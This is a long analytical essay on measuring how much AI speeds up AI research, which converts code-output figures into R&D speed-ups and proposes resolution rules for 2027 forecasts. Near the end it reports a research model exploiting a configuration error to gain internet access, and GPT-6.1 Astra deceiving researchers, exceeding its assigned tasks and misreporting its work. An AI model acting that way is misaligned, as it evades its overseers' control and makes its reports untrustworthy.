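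But that code may not be worth much. Kwa's colleagues at METR have used AI to diagram how all the tasks in a project depend on one another, and to redo a project's entire statistical method for one check. Nobody would have done either by hand. If half of Anthropic's lines were like this and each was worth a tenth of an ordinary line, the eightfold increase would again shrink to 4.4-fold. Dividing that by the 1.83 for wordiness would leave a 2.4-fold increase, for an uplift of 1.55.

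Some of the extra work is clearly valuable, which makes the discount hard to set. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut one type of error a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic presents this as work that wouldn't have happened otherwise, so its gain was the value of the fixes, which it presumably put at less than four years of an engineer's time.

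Kwa's model also assumes that researchers divide their time to produce as much research as possible. But they may write more code partly because directing an agent is fun. Counting code would then overstate the uplift, and Kwa suspects this problem grows as AI gets faster.

Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion. Nate Rush, who co-wrote the 2025 trial, finds a twofold uplift plausible but thinks Kwa relies too heavily on one measure. He says that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5-fold, which means an uplift of about 1.6 under Kwa's formula. Rush is also more worried about who counts as a contributor. Anthropic includes anyone who wrote code in the past twelve months, and the eightfold figure is an average, so a few people running many agents could account for much of it.

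After these objections, Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5. His other reason for expecting more than 2 is that AI helps with work other than coding. If it made that work 1.3 times as productive, his simplest estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.22. When Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would without AI, though the company expects the true figure was somewhat lower. Anthropic could narrow the range of estimates considerably by sampling its merged changes and checking how many its researchers would have written by hand.

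### From researcher uplift to R&D speed-up

Making researchers faster doesn't give them more chips to run experiments on. Kwa borrows a rule from Greenblatt to allow for this:

R&D speed-up = researcher uplift^0.55 × increase in computing power^0.45

To isolate the contribution of AI, set the second factor to 1, so that the company has the same computing power as it would have had anyway. An uplift of 2.83 then gives an R&D speed-up of 2.83^0.55, or about 1.77. The three kinds of speed-up are easy to confuse, and they differ greatly even in this simple case:

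| Quantity | What AI multiplies | Kwa's simplest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Coding speed-up | The speed of a coding task | 8 |
| Researcher uplift | A researcher's total useful output | 2.83 |
| R&D speed-up | The pace at which the company's AI improves | 1.77 |

Doubling the pace of progress would require AI to give researchers an uplift of about 3.5. If AI helped only with code, reaching that uplift would take about 12 times as much code as before AI, all of it as useful as the old code. Kwa thinks an uplift that large basically requires AI to automate more than 90% of coding.

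The exponents are rough estimates, and the result is sensitive to them. An uplift of 2.83 would speed up progress by a factor of 1.5 if the exponent on researchers' work were 0.4, and by a factor of more than 2 if it were 0.7.

When Anthropic released details of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it said that AI had sped up its progress by "well short of" a sustained doubling, and that the acceleration was mostly in engineering and less in research judgement. Kwa's method gives a fairly similar result. Code output in the first quarter was 5.8 times the old level, which gives an uplift of 2.4 and an R&D speed-up of 1.6, also less than a doubling.

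### Whether progress has actually sped up

Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic put the research speed-up at 1.5 times or more when it released Opus 5.5 in September, and at about 1.7 times when it released Haiku 5.5. On 5 November, METR published the report that led the AI Futures Project to move its forecast dates earlier.

METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, had access to internal data and held about 15 interviews with key staff. METR's main public measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score of Anthropic's models has grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 because it includes three models that Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026 and hadn't released.

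This measures the result of research, so it avoids the problems of counting code, but it doesn't by itself show what caused the acceleration. METR is confident that Anthropic's computing power for training didn't start growing faster, and it attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty, according to Infobae. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people rather than by making advances on its own.

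Inverting Greenblatt's rule converts METR's estimate into a researcher uplift. If the pace has risen by 90% and AI accounts for four-fifths of that, AI alone multiplies the pace by 1.72, which corresponds to an uplift of 2.7. This is close to Kwa's 2.5 to 2.8, which came from entirely different data. The match could easily be luck, though, because METR said it wouldn't be surprised by a true acceleration of 1.3 or 3, which would correspond to uplifts of about 1.5 and 5.7.

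The same arithmetic casts doubt on the gains of up to 12 times that Anthropic's staff reported in October. A true researcher uplift of 12 would give an R&D speed-up of 3.9, which is above METR's entire range. The staff may have been thinking of their coding, or of the tasks where AI helps most.

The 1.9 calls for caution. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, where AI tends to improve fastest, and METR warns that the earlier growth rate may have been unusually low. Anthropic's redactions also prevent outsiders from checking how METR arrived at the 80%. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agrees with many of METR's conclusions but says it's "hard to say exactly how much" AI is speeding up the company's research (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

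A single jump could also look like a faster trend. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview, examines whether the model's unusually large improvement was a temporary boost or the start of a faster pace. Mowshowitz thinks one could still argue from Anthropic's public models alone that there was one jump at Mythos and no change in the rate. That is much harder to argue when the unreleased models are included, because they continue the faster growth.

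Public models across the industry don't show the same acceleration. Epoch AI reports that the highest score on its index has risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year, since OpenAI introduced its first reasoning models in September 2024. Both results could be right, because they measure different things. A company that starts behind its rivals can double its own pace by catching up, without making the industry's best score rise any faster. Epoch also can't test models that companies keep private.

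It would help if all the companies reported the same measure. Mowshowitz writes in *AI #196* that in November OpenAI published how its models' perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) had improved over time and asked other companies to do the same. Perplexity covers only one stage of training, so it would miss improvements that come from teaching a model to reason or use tools.

It is reasonable to give METR's report more weight than any company's count of code or hours, because METR examined results and had no product to sell.

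### Who chooses the experiments

If people still make the decisions that matter most, automated coding may speed up research a little and then stop helping. Anthropic has tested Claude on several parts of research, and Claude does worse as the work requires more judgement.

Claude does best when someone else has set the goal. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns that these figures aren't speed-ups for real training, because they depend on how inefficient the original code was.

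In a more open-ended test, Claude agents studied whether a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. Without help, the strong model learns less from a weak supervisor than it would from correct answers. Two human researchers spent about a week on methods to close that gap and recovered 23% of it. The agents recovered 97% over 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and their methods didn't work as well on full-sized models.

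Anthropic also looked at 129 moments when one of its researchers chose a poor next step. It showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which was shown how the session ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model five months earlier. In 127 other cases where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Claude might therefore be useful for a second opinion, but replacing the researcher would probably have made those sessions worse.

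*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) reports a similar limit in a test outside the companies. Agents worked on two research questions and did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two cases are too few to estimate a failure rate, but they are a clear example of automated engineering without successful research.

Anthropic replies that AI research rarely depends on brilliant ideas. It says most progress comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again, and that Claude is good at this. If so, research could get much faster even while people keep choosing its direction. As the company sped up, it also found that human code review became a bottleneck. Its employees now have many more ideas and projects than they can pursue, which makes good judgement about what to drop more valuable.

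### From automated coding to AGI

Faster research would bring AGI sooner, but the number of years saved depends on how much research is left. If research permanently ran 1.77 times as fast as in 2024, someone who thinks AGI needs another 30 years at the 2024 pace would expect it in about 17 years, and someone who thinks it needs five would expect it in less than three. They would still disagree by about 14 years, despite accepting the same evidence about automation.

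Fitting those 30 years of progress into five would take an average speed-up of 6. By Greenblatt's rule, that requires a researcher uplift of about 26, if computing power grows as it would have anyway. In Kwa's simplest model, AI that helped only with code would have to multiply the amount of useful code by nearly 700. So automating coding won't be enough unless AI also takes over most of the thinking or researchers find a way to make progress with far fewer experiments.

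The argument for early AGI therefore usually relies on feedback, in which better AI speeds up research and research produces still better AI. Suppose an advance speeds up research enough to cause a further advance one-fifth as large, which causes another one-fifth as large as that, and so on. The advances would shrink toward zero and add up to only 1.25 times the original. If each advance caused another at least as large, the process would continue without further human input.

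In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam estimated in September 2026 that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. In the simple version above, that means each advance causes another between a tenth and a fifth as large. Cunningham and colleagues also concluded in September that the feedback wasn't yet strong enough. Naam still expects very rapid progress and acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

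METR's report came out two months later and is the best reason to think Naam's estimate may be too low. METR saw no sign of strong diminishing returns, or of shortages of data or computing power that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, and it concluded that there was a significant risk of still faster acceleration. But its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation, and it said it wasn't confident in the latest one. Whether the feedback can sustain itself depends on how much each further improvement in AI adds to the pace and how quickly new improvements become harder to find, so a doubled pace doesn't settle the question.

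Someone with the generalist view can therefore accept that AI will soon write all the code and still expect AGI to arrive late. She might think that research judgement will improve slowly, or that companies can't keep tripling their computing power every year. Kwa estimates that this tripling alone multiplies the effective input to research by about 1.6 a year, so a slowdown in investment could cancel much of what AI contributes. She might also believe that AGI requires abilities that nobody can acquire by running experiments on a computer, such as knowing how a hospital or a court works in practice.

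METR found a similar combination of views in its pilot survey of 8 experts and 10 superforecasters, conducted before the recent acceleration. One participant called superhuman coding "essentially the baseline scenario". Yet the median expert gave only a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster 8%, that AI progress would triple in speed for two years before 2029. When METR asked them to suppose that AI outperformed human researchers on month-long open-ended projects, the superforecasters' median rose to 18% and the experts' only to 20.5%, so the two groups nearly agreed.

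The experts generally assumed that a tripling would mean AGI had arrived, while the superforecasters were divided on whether it would.

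## Choosing the outcomes and setting the rules for 2027

METR ran that pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute in August 2025. It is the most direct evidence of which results about automated AI research would change forecasters' minds, and it shows how easy it is to pick a result that would not change any forecaster's mind.

### What the pilot survey found

METR measured AI progress by growth in effective compute, which is the factor by which computing power would have to grow for older algorithms to match a newer AI model. If the newer model uses twice the computing power, and its algorithms need half as much for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. METR asked whether, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by as large a factor as it had in the six years from the start of 2018. If it grew tenfold a year in those six years, or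 a millionfold in total, matching that in two years would take thousandfold growth each year.

When participants supposed that AI could outperform human researchers on month-long projects, the superforecasters' median probability of this tripling in pace rose from 8% to 18%, but the experts' median rose only from 20% to 20.5%. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that forecasters' estimates "increased to 18%" in this scenario, but that figure applies only to the superforecasters.

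A superforecaster who gave both median answers would have moved her odds of a tripling from 8:92 to 18:82, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 2.5 for the month-long result. She must also have given that result a chance of no more than 44% (8 ÷ 18), because a higher chance would have put her original forecast above 8%. An expert who answered 20% and 20.5% has a ratio of only 1.03 and could already have thought the result almost certain. That may be why imagining it made so little difference to the experts.

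A win for AI on RE-Bench's day-long tasks wouldn't have changed either group's views much, since many in both already expected it. One participant added that developers would train their models for a fixed set of tasks, even unintentionally. Another thought RE-Bench didn't test the novelty and open-ended planning that matter most for speeding up research.

Some outcomes would leave the two sides further apart. If a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the experts would consider a tripling in the speed of AI progress more likely than not, but some superforecasters would remain much more sceptical. The groups also disagreed about what would follow. The experts' median was above 18% for each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The gap remained even when both groups supposed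 that the tripling had happened.

All these numbers come from 18 people. Only one of the eight experts had a doctorate in computer science, and METR says the eight don't represent AI specialists in general. With eight answers, the median is the average of the middle two, so a change in one person's answer could account for the half-point rise. On several questions the participants' answers differed by a factor of a thousand or more, and some participants seem to have misunderstood the definition of a tripling.

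McCaslin and colleagues found other evidence that the results people watch most aren't the most informative. They interviewed 24 people about AI risk, asked for events that would change their minds, and turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight forecasters then judged how much they would learn from some of these questions and from the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative. The study was about human extinction rather than coding, and its sample was again tiny. But its requirement that interviewees name events they considered at least 10% likely carries over well, because even a decisive outcome is of little use if it almost certainly won't happen.

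### Eight outcomes for the end of 2027

The table lists eight possible outcomes by 31 December 2027, with a probability for each under the insider and generalist forecasts. The probabilities are illustrative, because nobody has surveyed both sides on these questions. They assume that someone measures each outcome properly and that the AI companies don't deliberately slow down much. The last two numerical columns give the likelihood ratios if the outcome happens and if it doesn't.

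| Outcome | Insider | Generalist | Ratio if yes | Ratio if no | What a "no" would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI writes 90% of merged production code at a leading AI company | 99% | 95% | 1.04 | 0.20 | Programmers returned to writing code by hand, which is very unlikely |
| AI passes 80% of a new issue benchmark published in early 2027 | 95% | 85% | 1.12 | 0.33 | Earlier scores owed a lot to memorised answers, or the new tests are faulty |
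| In blind review, maintainers merge agents' patches for issues of four to eight hours as often as engineers' | 70% | 30% | 2.3 | 0.43 | Agents can't yet replace an engineer for a day |
| A randomized trial finds experienced developers at least twice as fast with AI | 85% | 40% | 2.1 | 0.25 | AI saves much less time than its users believe |
| Ordinary software companies double releases per engineer without more failures | 35% | 10% | 3.5 | 0.72 | Little, since companies may be slow to reorganise |
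| Outside evaluators find that AI has doubled a company's R&D speed | 80% | 40% | 2.0 | 0.33 | Research judgement or computing power limits the gain |
| Agents finish half of a sample of week-long projects without human intervention | 60% | 15% | 4.0 | 0.47 | Agents still need supervision on longer work |
| A company has an automated coder | 50% | 3% | 17 | 0.52 | Full automation of coding will come after 2027, if it comes |

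Different outcomes are best for confirming and for refuting the insider forecast. An observer who starts at 25% for the insider forecast would rise to 85% if an automated coder arrived, but fall only to 15% if it didn't, because the insider forecast allows for automation soon after 2027. A doubling of speed in the randomized trial would raise her only to 41%, since a generalist could easily expect one, but a clear failure to find it would lower her to 8%.

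Published forecasts give some support for the 50% chance of an automated coder. The AI Futures Project's team now expects AI in 2027 that would need to be at least this capable. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 AI could build its own successor unaided. But a simple model by Thomas Kwa from February 2026, included in METR's *Notes*, predicts that AI will not do 99% of AI research and development until about 2032.

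The R&D outcome needs care because METR's estimate for Anthropic is already so close to the threshold that a second estimate could cross it by chance.

### Expected information

The expected information in an outcome combines both possible results into one number. If *p* is its probability under the insider forecast and *q* its probability under the generalist one, and the insider forecast is true, then:

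Expected information = p × log₂(p ÷ q) + (1 − p) × log₂[(1 − p) ÷ (1 − q)]

The unit is the bit, and one bit corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 2. For the week-long projects, *p* is 60% and *q* is 15%. A success has a ratio of 4, which is 2 bits in favour of the insider forecast, and a failure has a ratio of 0.47, which is 1.09 bits against it:

0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1.09 = 0.77 bits

The new issue benchmark, at 95% and 85%, gives much less:

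0.95 × 0.16 − 0.05 × 1.58 = 0.07 bits

On average, an observer would therefore learn as much from the week-long projects as from about ten independent benchmark results like this one. If the generalist forecast is true instead, the projects would give an average of 0.62 bits in its favour, and the benchmark would give 0.10.

These values depend heavily on the generalist probability. If people with the generalist forecast gave the week-long projects a 30% chance instead of 15%, the expected information would fall from 0.77 bits to 0.28. That is a good reason to ask them for their probabilities now. The Forecasting Research Institute already surveys experts and superforecasters every month, and it could ask both groups the same eight questions, along with staff at the AI companies.

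The automated coder is the best outcome in the table by this measure, at 1.55 bits. But the choice in its definition is hypothetical, so someone has to judge what a company would do. The expected information falls to 0.60 bits if that judge is wrong one time in ten, and to 0.28 bits if the judge is wrong one time in five. A less dramatic outcome that people can measure reliably may provide more information.

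### Outcomes that happen together

If all eight outcomes happen, multiplying the eight ratios in the table gives about 2,700, which would raise the observer's probability from 25% to 99.9%. That would be badly overconfident, because one much better AI model could produce most of the eight outcomes within a few months.

The correct calculation takes the outcomes in order and asks, under each forecast, how likely the next one is given those that have already happened:

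P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B, given A)

The results of the week-long projects and the blind review of shorter issues are not independent, because agents that can finish a week's work alone will usually produce good patches for a day's work too. If agents that succeed at the long projects have a 95% chance of succeeding at the short issues under the insider forecast and 90% under the generalist one, the probability of both successes is 57% under the insider forecast and 13.5% under the generalist one. The combined ratio is 4.2, which raises the observer's probability for the insider forecast from 25% to 58%. Multiplying the separate ratios, 4 and 2.3, would give 9.3 and raise it too far, to 76%.

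The code share and the new benchmark also add little evidence once models have succeeded at the longer tasks. Releases per engineer probably add more, because they depend on review and planning at ordinary companies as well as on the models.

Outcomes with separate causes can still share a measurement error. METR has produced much of the best evidence on maintainers' decisions, developers' speed and research speed at Anthropic. If METR measured all three in 2027 and its methods tended to overstate what AI can do, that bias alone could make all three results positive. Having different organisations measure at least some of the outcomes would reduce this risk, though few others have the access or the experience.

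### What to fix in advance

A rule for judging an outcome has to define the outcome and specify who will measure it, on what sample and on what date, before anyone knows the result.

The definition has to specify what to count. The AI share of one project's code ranged from 50% to 92% depending on the counting rules, and "productivity" is just as ambiguous. Respondents to METR's survey reported a median gain of 3x in speed but at most 2x in value, so a rule requiring developers to be "twice as productive" could resolve either way based on the same answers.

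Naming the measurer in advance stops each side from waiting for several estimates and then choosing one. The measurer should also promise to publish the result, whatever it is, and to report any failure to get one.

With a small sample, the outcome can depend on luck. If agents' true success rate were 40%, they would still have about a 24% chance of succeeding on at least half of 20 projects, but only about a 7% chance of succeeding on at least half of 60. The rule should also specify whether the central estimate or the whole interval has to pass the threshold. In METR's late-2025 trial, the interval for the returning developers' speed-up was 0.92 to 1.61. With a threshold of 1.2, the central estimate would have passed, but the interval would have given no clear answer.

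The probabilities need a set date, just as the outcome does. Forecasters who write theirs in December 2026 will have seen different models from those who write theirs in September 2027, so a ratio that mixes the two will partly reflect who answered later.

### When the measurement breaks down

Researchers may struggle to recruit developers who will work without AI, as METR did in late 2025. If nobody can run the trial, that should not count as a "no". It should not count as a "yes" either, because both forecasts predicted that programmers would come to depend on AI.

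A partly spoiled trial can still give an answer. If it finds that developers are twice as fast even without the tasks they withheld, the rule can accept a "yes". For a "no", the researchers need to know how much work is missing. If AI did all the withheld work instantly, then:

Largest possible speed-up = measured speed-up ÷ (1 − share of work withheld)

A trial that measured a speed-up of 1.3 could therefore rule out a speed-up of 2 for its participants only if they had withheld less than 35% of their work, counted in hours without AI. The rule should classify everything in between as "unresolved". It also needs a limit on refusals, since the formula doesn't cover people who never joined.

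A trial that compares a new model with an older one, like METR's trial of Fable 5 and Opus 4.6, avoids the problem but measures a different outcome. To use it as a substitute, both sides have to give that outcome separate probabilities in advance.

Only the companies hold the data needed to measure research speed. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) calls their internal productivity metrics and records of code changes the most informative evidence on AI's role in AI research, and proposes that the companies share this evidence with regulators or independent evaluators, perhaps through a trusted consortium. It also warns that if progress is getting harder, more automation might only maintain the present pace. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites OpenAI's report in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power spent on running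 coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. Even an increase that large could occur without research advancing any faster.

Outside review of private evidence has some precedent. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* assesses a February 2026 risk report by Anthropic that relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR received a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions, and tried to mark every conclusion that depended on non-public information. The 2027 rules could accept a company's figure only if an evaluator named in advance had checked the underlying records and was free to publish a "yes" or "no" without the company's approval.

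If companies can wait for the result before deciding whether to publish, their silence is evidence about the result. Suppose a company whose research speed had doubled would publish an outside check 70% of the time, and one whose speed hadn't doubled never would. With the table's probabilities of 80% and 40%, the chance of silence would be 44% under the insider forecast and 72% under the generalist one, a ratio of 0.61. This is weaker evidence against the insider forecast than a published "no", which has a ratio of 0.33. Companies might also stay quiet about fast progress to keep it from rivals, which would bring the ratio closer to 1. If they committed early to publishing, we wouldn't have to guess why they were silent.

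A company's rating of its own model shouldn't decide the outcome without an outside check. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's statement that GPT-6.2 Astra is its first publicly released model to reach its High threshold for AI self-improvement, and he gives the company credit for admitting it. Such a rating can bring scrutiny as well as customers, so it could be too low as easily as too high.

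A benchmark can prove faulty after everyone has agreed to use it, as SWE-bench Pro did less than a year after OpenAI recommended it. The best system scored 80.3%, but 27.4% of the tasks were judged broken. Its score on the sound tasks could therefore be anywhere from 73% to 100%, too wide a range to show whether it had reached 80%. A rule should name a panel to remove faulty tasks before scoring, and cancel the outcome if the panel rejects more than, say, a fifth of all tasks.

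A benchmark whose tasks change needs a rule for which set of tasks counts. For LiveCodeBench Pro, the Forecasting Research Institute takes the best score on any set. This keeps the answer stable but makes a "yes" more likely, because each new set gives AI another chance to score unusually well.

### Deliberate slowdowns

If AI companies deliberately slow down, an outcome might not happen by the end of 2027 even if the insider forecast was right about the technology. The AI Futures Project did not decide until August 2026 to leave such slowdowns out of its forecasts. Before then, its documents implied that the forecasts allowed for slowdowns, but some of its forecasters assumed there would be none.

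OpenAI slowed its AI training more than once in 2026. In August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on models it meant to release, and that its largest planned training run remained on hold. It had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. In September it stopped training its most capable models after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October. That was 11 days after the pause began, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.

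The two pauses total 25 days, so even if they had stopped all of OpenAI's research, they would have delayed an automated coder there by less than a month, much less than the uncertainty in anyone's forecast. The company's new safeguards may slow it more in the long run. Profil's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности* reports OpenAI's estimate that monitoring its most capable models adds about 20% to the computing power they use. If that applied to all its research and OpenAI bought no extra chips, the models would have 83% as much computing power as before. By Greenblatt's rule for R&D speed, research would then go about 8% slower, a loss of roughly a month over the thirteen months to the end of 2027. The actual delay is probably shorter, since OpenAI doesn't monitor everything this closely.

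The September pause also stopped OpenAI's staff from running its most capable models internally for 11 days. This was an unplanned, shorter version of an experiment METR has proposed, which would take AI away from people for a month to find out what it is worth to them. OpenAI could compare its researchers' output during the pause with their output in the weeks before and after. The result would be hard to interpret, though, because training had also stopped and some staff were presumably working on security instead.

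GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to classify. OpenAI had planned to release it in October but cancelled the release. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model was expected to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help, but that in internal tests it tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that the model wasn't as good as it wanted at "staying within scope and authorization". OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, so the public got an improved Astra two and a half to seven weeks later than planned.

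OpenAI's decision not to sell its more capable model shouldn't count as a deliberate slowdown, though someone with the insider forecast could call it one. The model exceeded its authority and misreported its work, so a company couldn't trust it to replace its engineers. Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project has suggested that alignment (getting AI to do what people intend) could become the bottleneck for the automated coder. If so, time spent correcting a model's behaviour is part of the technical work, and the forecast should already have allowed for it.

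A workable rule would count time spent waiting for a government, a rival or a security upgrade as a slowdown, but not time spent making a model reliable enough for its ordinary work. Some cases will fall between the two, as the September pause did, and a referee named in advance would have to decide them. The rule should also count any model that a company uses internally, so that postponing a public release makes no difference.

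The rule also needs a minimum length for slowdowns, or people could blame every missed forecast on a short one. It might ignore slowdowns that total less than 60 days at the leading company. For longer ones, it would extend the deadline by the number of days lost, up to six months. The result on the original date should also stay on the record, so that nobody can postpone a forecast indefinitely.

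A miss should also count for less after a slowdown. Suppose the insider forecast for an automated coder by the end of 2027 is 50% at full speed but 20% after a long slowdown, while the generalist forecast stays at 3%. Without a slowdown, a miss lowers the observer's probability for the insider view from 25% to 15%. With one, a miss is 80 ÷ 97, or 0.82, times as likely under the insider forecast as under the generalist one, so her probability falls only to 22%. If the automated coder arrives despite the slowdown, it should count in full.

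A slowdown may itself be evidence. OpenAI paused because its agents had become good at getting past its security, and a long, widespread slowdown seems more likely if AI is improving fast. But public pressure after an accident could also cause one when progress is slow. Anyone who wants to count a slowdown in favour of the insider forecast should state beforehand how likely it is under each forecast, as with any other outcome.

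### The same rule written badly and well

A badly written version of the outcome for week-long projects might read:

> By the end of 2027, AI agents will be able to complete week-long software projects without human help.

One impressive example could satisfy this. An enthusiast might say that the translation of Bun already does, because it took 11 days, and a sceptic would reply that Bun's creator spent most of that time supervising. It is unclear from the sentence whether the week means a week of work for a person or for an agent, how often the agents have to succeed, or who decides that a project is complete.

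A better version takes longer to write:

The outcome is "yes" if maintainers accept an agent's work on at least 30 of 60 projects. By 31 March 2027, both sides name an evaluator and a list of 20 active software repositories. The evaluator draws the 60 projects at random from requests that users post there between July and September. Two engineers who know the code must each estimate that a project would take 30 to 50 hours without AI. The agent gets one attempt per project, with the request and the repository but no tests written for the task. It may use any model that an AI company was using by 1 October 2027, whether or not the company had released it. The agent may ask the user what they want, but any advice on how to do the work counts as human intervention, and the agent then fails that project. Engineers also do 30 of the projects, and maintainers review all 90 submissions without knowing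 who or what produced them. If they accept fewer than 15 of the engineers' submissions, the evaluator cancels the test. The evaluator publishes the result by 31 December 2027. If the leading company has deliberately slowed down for at least 60 days in total, the evaluator repeats the test after the same number of days, up to six months, and publishes both results.

The engineers' submissions keep the review blind and show how strict the maintainers are. When METR had maintainers review old human patches, they accepted 68%. If the maintainers here are equally strict, agents would need about 74% of the engineers' acceptance rate to get a "yes". That is a little easier than matching the engineers, so the generalist probability shouldn't be too close to zero.

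At METR's original rate of $150 an hour, the engineers' 30 projects would cost about $180,000, not including the cost of paying the maintainers or running the agents. A cheaper test could use fewer projects, but luck would decide more of the results. People could still argue about whether a user's answer contained technical advice, or whether 20 repositories represent software in general, but they would do so in March, before either side knew which answer would help its case.
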